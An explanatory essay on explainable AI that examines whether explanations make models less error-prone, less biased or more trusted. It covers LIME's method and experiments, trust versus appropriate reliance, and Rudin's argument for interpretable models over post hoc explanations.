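# Do explanations make AI systems less error-prone, less biased and more trusted?

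## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. This is difficult with most modern systems. A neural network can contain millions of interconnected variables, and nobody can tell from them why the network recommended one loan applicant over another. Engineers call such a model a black box. An explanation is information given with an AI output to tell people why the system produced it.

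Companies and researchers have promised many benefits from explanations. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a design guide, calls them "critical for building trust". IBM's *What is explainable AI?* says that they make models easier to audit and reduce legal and security risks. In ITPro's *Why transparency is key to promoting trust in artificial intelligence*, the software executive Oleg Rogynskyy says that explainability techniques can detect and then remove biases. The best-known academic support is an older paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories). They argued that explanations matter for "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided that the explanations are faithful and intelligible.

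Much of the later literature assumed that explainability would "build trust", according to *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics. The review found unclear evidence about when it does so and little discussion of whether the explanations themselves were accurate.

### Four claims in one

The popular version of the claim is that more explainable systems make fewer errors and discriminate less, and that people trust them more. This combines four claims about different people. A bank that uses a model to recommend approving or refusing loans would have a stake in all four.

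The bank's developers might use explanations to find faults in the model. If they learn that it depends on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts repayment in the training data but not outside it, they can repair the model before it does harm. The loan officer cannot change the model. She sees its recommendation on one application and has to accept or override it, and the claim in her case is that an explanation helps her make fewer errors.

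The claim about bias is that explanations expose it and also lead to fairer decisions. These are separate effects, since exposing bias does not by itself make any decision fairer. Auditors and regulators want to know whether the model treats men and women alike, and the officer or the applicant might use an explanation to catch an unfair refusal. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate through a proxy such as postcode, which correlates with race. The last claim is that explanations raise the officer's or the applicant's trust in the system, or restore it after a failure.

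Any of these can hold while the others fail, and achieving one can undermine another. An explanation that reveals how much weight a model gives to postcode helps the auditor but should lower everyone's trust in the model. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, argues that the "explainability-trust hypothesis", the idea that explanations promote trust, is incomplete because an explanation can also show that a prediction is wrong, in which case distrust is the right response. Explanations can also raise trust while leaving applicants worse off, if they persuade people to trust a model more than they should. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) measures how far extra information in an explanation can produce this excess trust.

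### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 a year, has missed two card payments and has held the same job for ten years. Suppose also that the model recommends refusal. The bank could explain the recommendation in several ways.

- A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input pushed the output up or down. Here it might be a small bar chart: income −12 points, missed payments −9, time in job +5. For a text the parts are words, and for a photograph they are image regions. LIME produces explanations of this kind.
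- A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision: "with 5,000 more income you would have been accepted". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these for people on the receiving end of automated decisions, who may want to understand a refusal, contest it or get a different answer next time. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and one may involve more than one change. An example in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) combines 5,000 more income with a higher account balance.
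- The bank can show similar past cases, say three earlier applicants with nearly the same figures, two of whom failed to repay.
- A written rationale is a paragraph of ordinary prose about the refusal. When a language model writes out step-by-step reasoning together with its answer, the result is a chain-of-thought explanation.
- An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can follow its own workings. The bank might give one point for an income of at least 35,000, one for a clean payment record and one for five years in the same job, and lend to anyone with two points. This applicant has one.

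Attributions and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations, which software computes for a finished model that is too complex to read directly. These explanations may not match how the model works. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the output. The scoring rule is automatically faithful because it is the model, but a written rationale may not be. It may discuss only income when postcode made the difference to the score, and the officer could not tell this from the text.

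Ribeiro and colleagues require LIME's attributions only to match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, and they warn that features that matter there may not matter elsewhere. Anyone with access to the model can verify a counterfactual by re-running the model with an income of 35,000, but a true counterfactual can still leave out the important part. For example, the same applicant might have got the loan at 30,000 with a different postcode.

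Faithfulness is also different from correctness. If a system wrongly refuses a request, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the refusal helps only if somebody recognises the mistake.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the system will perform well. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaire items such as "I trust the AI system's outputs". Reliance is whether the user follows the system's output or overrides it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, but it also distinguishes trusting from acting.

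Trust and reliance are fairly loosely connected. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations at r = .425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect it. For example, an officer with forty files left at four o'clock may well follow a system she doubts. Higher trust scores alone therefore don't establish that decisions changed.

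How often users follow an AI is also weak evidence of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases and users who follow it in two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy could be 100%, if they override only its wrong answers, or 33.3%, if they override only its right ones.

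Users need appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also measure error recovery, the share of the system's wrong answers that users reject and replace with the right one. Rejecting a wrong answer is enough on a yes/no question, but on a multiple-choice question a user can reject it and still pick another wrong option.

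The loan officer's agreement with the AI is no evidence of reliance if she would have refused the loan anyway, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a measure that starts from the person's own initial answer. Its two parts are how often people keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong, and how often they drop a wrong answer for correct advice. Asking for an initial answer has become the norm, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed did so. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the AI's recommendation from the start, arguing that many real jobs include no independent first decision and that people may anchor on their first guess.

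The claim about trust differs from the other three because more trust is good only if the system deserves it, whereas fewer errors are good in any system. People tend to rely on systems they trust, and relying on a bad system leads to bad decisions. In the experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong. An explanation that made participants more willing to accept every answer would not have improved their judgments overall, since each extra acceptance was as likely to be wrong as right. Similarly, restoring users' trust after a failure helps them only if the developers have fixed the system. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns more broadly that poor explanations can themselves cause wrong decisions.

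### What to compare with what

To find out whether explanations help the loan officer, an experimenter needs a comparison group that doesn't get them. That group can either work without AI or see the AI's answer with no explanation. The choice matters a lot because, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes from earlier work, access to an AI's predictions tends to raise accuracy well above what people manage unaided. If an AI is better at the task than people are, the group given its answers and explanations will therefore almost always do better than unaided people, even if nobody reads the explanations.

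Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment that allows both comparisons on the same 27 people, who solved visual puzzles by inferring a missing panel. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise, then saw an explanation (a heat map or a written rationale) and could revise again. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Participants were therefore almost 12 points more accurate with the explained system than with no AI, but no more accurate than with the AI's answer alone. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely moved when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

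To measure the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare the AI's answer plus an explanation against the answer alone. This comparison can favour the explanation. The same team gave separate groups of 20 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a rationale from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this comparison in formal terms. They score each decision by its usefulness and write *B* for the average score of people who have the case, the AI's answer and the explanation, and *B*₋ for the average score of people who have only the case and the AI's answer. The value of the explanation is *B* − *B*₋, which can be negative. They also prove that for a perfectly rational user, one who already knows how cases, answers and outcomes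 go together, the difference is exactly zero. The software computes the explanation from the case and the answer, so it cannot contain anything about the outcome that was not already in them. If explanations help, they help because real people fail to use everything in front of them, and whether a given explanation makes up for that is something only an experiment can show. (A meta-analysis of 370 studies that they cite found no significant improvement on average.)

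Even this comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the explanation's content. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, highlighting the words LIME selected raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error.

The same logic applies to the other claims. A fair test of whether explanations help developers find faults compares developers who have explanations with developers who have the same model, data and time but no explanations.

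### A worked example

An average can also hide what users are doing. Suppose that users decide 100 yes/no cases with an AI's help. Without explanations, they follow 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 92% and 80%. These figures are invented, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several studies in which explanations increased agreement whether or not the AI was right.

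As Schoeffer and colleagues set out, the number of correct final decisions is the number of right AI answers that users follow plus the number of wrong ones they override.

| | AI right in 80 cases: answer alone | AI right in 80 cases: with explanation | AI right in 60 cases: answer alone | AI right in 60 cases: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 68 | 73.6 | 51 | 55.2 |
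| Wrong answers overridden | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 77.6 | 67 | 63.2 |

Explanations raise accuracy from 76% to 77.6% with the better AI but lower it from 67% to 63.2% with the worse one. Users behave the same way with both AIs, catching half as many of the AI's errors when they see explanations as when they don't. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, explanations change accuracy by 0.07*p* − 0.20(1 − *p*), so they raise it only when *p* is above about 74%.

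This affects how to read the literature, because experimenters often set *p* themselves by choosing which items to show. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* set it at 50%, and Cohen and colleagues set it at 60% in the puzzle and logic comparisons that used separate groups. Explanations would have lowered the invented users' scores by 6.5 points at 50% and 3.8 points at 60%. The gain with the better AI is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would have scored 80%.

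Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report a real but milder case in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With written explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%. The second difference is small enough to be chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, which the team attributes to people agreeing with the AI more often, with no sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. The most accurate of the four groups reached 66.9%, about 8 points below what they would have scored by accepting all the AI's advice.

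## The case for explanations: LIME and its experiments

The researchers who ran the used-car experiment knew that their AI was right 75% of the time, but a company about to deploy a model has only an estimate of its accuracy, which can be far too high. Ribeiro and colleagues began their 2016 argument for explanations with this problem.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

Developers usually hold back part of their labelled data, train the model on the rest, and count how many held-out cases it gets right. This accuracy figure is a good guide only if the held-out data resembles the data the model will be used on. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. A model could score well on held-out patients by using the ID number, but the number would be useless for predicting new patients' outcomes. Accuracy may also be the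 wrong thing to measure. A service that recommends articles might raise its accuracy by promoting clickbait and lose readers as a result.

The paper's main example uses 20 newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts long used to compare classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts in an atheism group from posts in a Christianity group, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that the model was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. In *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, a Data Skeptic podcast interview, Ribeiro added that the name Keith appeared in 12% of the atheism posts, because of one frequent poster, and in none of the Christianity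 posts. The held-out posts contained the same headers and name, so relying on them raised the model's measured accuracy but would not help it classify a web page about religion.

Reading a model's mistakes doesn't reliably reveal such a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many errors on the newsgroup data without noticing what was wrong with it. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers with the same fault.

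Their proposal uses knowledge that people have but accuracy figures don't capture. English readers know, for example, that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. If people can see which words the model used, they can reject the prediction, choose a different model, or clean the data and train again. The paper distinguishes between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. The first is close to what later researchers call reliance.

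Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate trust in a prediction with the example of a doctor whose computer predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor compares the list with what she knows. They call it "clear" that explanations put her in a much better position to decide, but they did not test this, and none of their experiments concerned decisions in a system that anyone was using.

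Ribeiro told Data Skeptic about a real medical case. Rich Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, was developing a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could admit them and send the others home. A friend's model, which consisted of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthma actually raises the risk, but doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. Testing on held-out patients could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same extra care. Caruana did not deploy the neural network. The case is good evidence that people benefit from seeing a model's reasons, but those reasons came from an interpretable model, and LIME might or might not have revealed them.

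### How LIME works

The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the software never looks inside the model and only needs to run it. "Local" means that the explanation covers the model's behaviour near one case. Even a very complicated model usually behaves simply in a small enough neighbourhood, Ribeiro argues, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. To explain a prediction, the software goes through these steps:

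1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model itself may use quite different features that mean nothing to people.
2. It makes many altered copies of the input with some parts switched off, by deleting random words or turning random patches grey.
3. It runs the model on each copy and records the probability that comes out.
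4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. A copy with one word missing counts for a lot, and a copy with nearly every word missing counts for little.
5. It fits a small linear model, a weighted sum of a few parts, to the recorded probabilities. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of a case *x* as a minimisation over a family *G* of simple models:

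ξ(*x*) = argmin *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*), for *g* in *G*

Here "argmin" means the *g* that makes the rest of the expression as small as possible, and ξ(*x*) is the resulting explanation. The other symbols are as follows.

- *f* is the model, and *f*(*x*) is the probability it gives to the class in question, such as "Atheism".
- *g* is a candidate explanation. In the paper every *g* is linear.
- πₓ(*z*) is the closeness of an altered copy *z* to *x*. The paper uses exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ controls how fast the weight falls as copies get further away.
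- *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) measures how badly *g* matches *f* near *x*. It is the sum, over all the copies, of πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts are switched on.
- Ω(*g*) is the complexity of *g*. The paper treats it as a hard limit: zero if *g* uses at most *K* parts and infinite if it uses more.

*L* keeps the explanation faithful and Ω keeps it short. Solving the problem exactly would take too long, so the software first selects *K* parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those parts by least squares.

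Take a message with only two words, "Posting" and "God". There are four versions of it, and suppose that the model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Words present | *z*′ | Probability of "Atheism" |
|---|---|---|
| "Posting" and "God" | (1, 1) | 0.90 |
| "God" only | (0, 1) | 0.35 |
| "Posting" only | (1, 0) | 0.95 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.40 |

Deleting "Posting" lowers the probability by 0.55 whether or not "God" is there, and deleting "God" raises it by 0.05 either way. A linear model that starts at 0.40, adds 0.55 if "Posting" is present and subtracts 0.05 if "God" is present therefore matches all four rows exactly. The explanation consists of the two weights, +0.55 for "Posting" and −0.05 for "God". A reader can see from them that the classifier relied on the message's header.

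The closeness weights make no difference here because the fit is perfect, but they matter when words interact. If the last probability were 0.60 instead of 0.40, no weighted sum would match all four rows. If the squared distance is the number of deleted words and σ is 1, the original message has a closeness weight of 1, the one-word versions 0.37 each and the empty one 0.14. The best fit then gives about +0.50 to "Posting" and −0.10 to "God", and it is off by 0.01 on the original message and by 0.11 on the empty one. If all four versions counted equally, the best fit would give +0.45 and −0.15, with an error of 0.05 on all four. The explanation therefore depends partly on σ, which somebody has to choose.

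Ribeiro's April 2016 blog post *LIME* tests an explanation of a real prediction. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gave a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of belonging to the atheism group. LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should have lowered the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The model's actual output without them was close to that. Anyone who can run a model can check an explanation this way.

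For a photograph, the explanation is a copy with everything greyed out except the most influential patches. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, tried this on a picture of a tree frog. Google's Inception network, an image classifier, had labelled the picture correctly but also given some probability to "pool table". The patches behind "pool table" included the frog's hands and eyes, which look a bit like billiard balls on a green background.

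A linear explanation does not show which cases it covers, however, so readers may apply it too widely. LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, raised this problem in *Anchors* (2018), using the example of a model that rates the sentiment of reviews. In a sentence with "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader might then expect "not" to count as positive in "not good" as well. *Anchors* proposes an if-then rule instead: if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model almost always predicts a positive review. In the paper's user study, people with such rules predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations or none.

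Because the copies are random, repeated runs on the same case can also produce different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) lists this among several weaknesses. People still use LIME despite them. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the 2016 paper by January 2025, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) says LIME remains popular.

### Choosing which cases to show

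One explanation may be enough to judge one prediction, but someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to see several and doesn't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which picks a small set of cases that together cover the features the model uses most. "SP" stands for "submodular pick". The method relies on submodularity, which here means that each added case increases coverage less as the set grows.

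The software first runs LIME on every available case. It then scores each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the cases, so a word that matters in many posts scores higher than one that matters in only one. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations she is willing to read, and the software looks for the set of *B* cases with the highest coverage.

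Suppose SP-LIME must choose two of three posts to show the user. The explanations of posts 1 and 2 each give "Posting" a weight of 0.50 and "Host" a weight of 0.32, and the explanation of post 3 gives "Keith" a weight of 0.36. The importance scores are then 1.0 for "Posting", 0.8 for "Host" and 0.6 for "Keith". Post 1 covers words with a total importance of 1.8. Adding post 2 would leave that total unchanged, while adding post 3 would raise it to 2.4, so SP-LIME shows posts 1 and 3. A random choice could have shown posts 1 and 2, leaving the user unaware that the model also relies on "Keith".

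Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME adds one case at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The paper leaves open how to do the same for images, where there is no obvious way to match patches across photographs as one can match words across texts.

### Experiments with simulated users

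In the paper's first experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, and used programs to simulate users instead of recruiting people.

The researchers tested whether explanations are faithful on two kinds of model that are simple enough to read, logistic regression and decision trees, and limited each to ten words per review. They therefore knew exactly which words the model had used. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these words on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. This is a sensible check, but it covers only models that don't need LIME, and a method could list all the right words and still get their weights wrong.

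The next experiment tested trust in single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random 25% of the words as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those words were removed. The simulated user saw only the explanation, subtracted the weights of the marked words and rejected the prediction if the answer flipped. The researchers scored these judgments out of 100 using F1, which penalises both trusting too much and trusting too little. LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 across four kinds of model and two sets of reviews. An older method based on gradients scored between 81.7 and 94.3, and explanations made of random words scored about 14.

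These scores are less informative about people than they may seem, because the simulated user recognises every bad word and does the arithmetic without error. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether LIME's weights predict what the model does when words are removed, which is close to what LIME fits them to do. The scores are evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, but the experiment assumes that people can use them as well as the simulated user does.

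The last simulation tested whether a user could choose the better of two models by looking at explanations. The researchers added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart, so validation accuracy didn't show which was better. The simulated user looked at some explanations, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better model most often when SP-LIME selected the cases to explain. Its advantage over random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

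### Experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether real people could choose the better of two classifiers. They removed many of the misleading features, such as headers, from a copy of the newsgroup data and trained a second model of the same kind on it. On held-out newsgroup posts, the original model got 94.0% right and the model trained on the cleaned data got 88.6%. The researchers also collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. On these pages, the original model got 57.3% right, not much better than guessing, and the second model got 69.0%.

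The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six posts with explanations of up to six words from both models, side by side, and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. There were four groups of 100 people, one for each combination of explanation method (LIME or a simpler "greedy" method) and way of choosing posts (at random or by submodular pick). All four groups did well, and the group with LIME and submodular pick did best. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that people had picked the right model 89% of the time.

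The paper compares this with picking the model with the higher test accuracy, which gives the wrong answer every time. No group saw the same posts and predictions without explanations, so the added effect of the explanations is unknown, though it may well have been large. Ribeiro said that the two models mostly made the same predictions for different reasons, so people without explanations would have had little basis for choosing. Most participants also said they chose the model with the more meaningful words.

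In the second experiment, workers tried to repair the original model. Ten people each read ten posts with explanations and clicked on words that the model should not be using. The researchers deleted those words and retrained, which gave ten new models. Five new people then worked on each of the ten, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 models after the third round. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. When SP-LIME chose the posts, workers deleted about 200 words over the three rounds leading to each final model, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these.

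According to Ribeiro, accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to about 72%. No worker had seen these pages or knew that they existed. This is the paper's best evidence that explanations can make a system less error-prone, because the experiment measured the repaired model's accuracy on new data. Again, no comparison group deleted words without seeing explanations. The closest comparison is Ribeiro's own cleaning of the data without LIME, which reached only 69%, but that compares many workers with one researcher. The experiment also used a fault that any reader could recognise. Ribeiro told the interviewer that he didn't know how useful LIME would be for something like genome data, where people have little intuition about what a model should use.

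The husky and wolf experiment is the best known. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches the model had used, and answered the same questions again.

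Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and afterwards only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or the background as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three independent readers. The students who suspected snow at first had also suggested other patterns, and they were much more certain after seeing the explanations.

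Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. A more serious problem is that no control group saw the photographs twice without explanations. The two mistakes were clues in themselves, so a second look could have led some students to notice the snow. Hearing the same questions again may also have suggested to some that their first answers were wrong. These effects probably don't account for all 13 extra mentions of snow, but the design can't separate them from the effect of LIME. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise the lack of a control group with uninformative explanations. Their own test used similar photographs and separate groups, but not LIME, and found that some attribution methods did help.

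The model's fault was also easy to find, perhaps easier than faults that nobody planted. The researchers had given the model one large fault, which was visible in every photograph. Students who know about spurious correlations can work out most of the answer from an image that highlights the snow and greys out the wolf.

### Whether trust rose or fell

Only the husky experiment asked people directly whether they trusted a model, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, lists trust as an outcome of that experiment. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) criticises Ribeiro and colleagues for never defining trust and for sometimes inferring it from which classifier people chose. The first criticism is a little harsh, because Ribeiro and colleagues do distinguish between trusting a prediction and trusting a model, but the second is fair. People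 can pick the better of two classifiers without trusting either, and the better one here was still wrong on 31% of the web pages.

Where Ribeiro and colleagues measured trust, it fell, as it should have for a model as bad as the husky one. This supports using explanations to expose bad models, but it isn't evidence that explanations restore trust. That would require a good model that people doubted and came to trust after seeing its explanations, and none of the experiments had one. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the paper used models the researchers knew to be untrustworthy and tested whether people could tell. He said he did not know how he would measure trust in a model that deserved it, except by having people use the model or pay for it.

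Later writers have often made broader claims for explanations. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Explainable AI* that explanations help to detect errors, ensure impartial decisions and boost users' confidence. The 2016 experiments support the claim about errors, at least for faults that people can recognise. They did not measure discrimination. Ribeiro suggested in the interview that people would know racism in a policing model when they saw it, but he gave this as an intuition.

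The paper does contain one example of an explanation increasing trust. The Inception network was shown a picture of a dog playing an acoustic guitar, and its top prediction was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even when the top prediction is wrong, because it shows that the model is not behaving unreasonably. Ribeiro said in the interview that he still trusted the model despite the mistake.

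This is reasonable as a judgment about the model. A network that confuses two guitars because of their fretboards is probably more useful on other pictures than one that relies on the carpet. But for someone who has to act on this particular label, the same explanation makes a wrong answer look more plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues report no experiment on whether seeing such an explanation makes people more willing to accept the wrong answer as well as the model.

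## The case against explaining opaque models

LIME's explanation of the guitar photograph was probably a fair account of what the network had used, even though the label was wrong. Some critics, of whom the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best known, doubt that explanations of opaque models can be relied on even to show what a model used. Others argue that a reliable explanation would still be no reason to accept an answer. The best-known version of this argument comes from three researchers in medical AI, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who recommend a different remedy from Rudin's.

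### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is concerned with decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation is a second model, which software builds to reproduce most of the behaviour of the first.
2. If the second model matched the first completely, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the original.
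3. So if people still need the original, the explanation must be wrong about it in some cases.
4. Users can't tell which cases these are, so they can't rely on the explanation, or on the original model because of it.
5. For most high-stakes problems, researchers can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one.
6. They should therefore use the interpretable model and stop explaining the opaque one.

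An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases, for example, is wrong in the other 10%. Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

An explanation model can match every output of the original model and still be wrong about how it works, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both features correlate with race in the American data she has worked with. An explanation model could therefore predict the outputs fairly well using race alone, and give race as the reason for a defendant's prediction even though race was not an input to the original model.

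An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out the important part. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses it. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label make the method look more informative than it is.

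The claim that explanations "must be wrong" means only that they are wrong for some possible input, which may be very different from the case being explained. LIME's weights for "Posting" and "God" matched the invented classifier on all four versions of the two-word message, even though they were not a copy of it. Counterfactuals don't imitate the model, and the bank can verify them by re-running it. Rudin's other objections to counterfactuals, such as the difficulty of combining them with facts that are not in the database, concern their usefulness rather than their truth.

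It also doesn't follow that explanations shouldn't be relied on because they are sometimes wrong. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that scientists learn much from idealised models that are literally false. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists became more accurate. They add that we rely on human experts even though experts often explain their judgments in ways that don't match how they reached them. This comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because people rely on experts largely for their record, and an AI with a good record would deserve the same reliance without any explanation.

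How much error is tolerable depends on who is using the explanation. A loan officer reviewing a single application cannot tell whether its explanation is among the 10% that are wrong. A developer looking for a fault that affects thousands of predictions will probably still find it if a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Rudin comes close to conceding this. She describes a chest X-ray neural network that was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient. She writes that researchers would have noticed this if they had used an interpretable model "or even an explainable model".

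### Whether interpretable models are available

Rudin's recommendation depends on interpretable models being as accurate as opaque ones. Her main evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial product American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The model predicts that nobody else will be arrested in that time. The two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives on data from Broward County, Florida.

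The short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a 130-entry form has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by searching for the rule list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, adding a rule is only worthwhile if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A list of four rules that gets 33% of cases wrong would score 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37, which is better than the 0.40 for a list of ten rules that gets 30% wrong. Checking every possible list would take far too long even for a small dataset, but CORELS eliminates most of them mathematically and solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

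Rudin gives a second example from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Her team entered an interpretable model instead. It performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin also has a theory of why simple, accurate models should exist. When data is limited, many quite different models usually fit it about equally well. If this set of models is large, it probably includes a simple one. She presents this argument only as plausible, and admits that the simple model may be hard to find.

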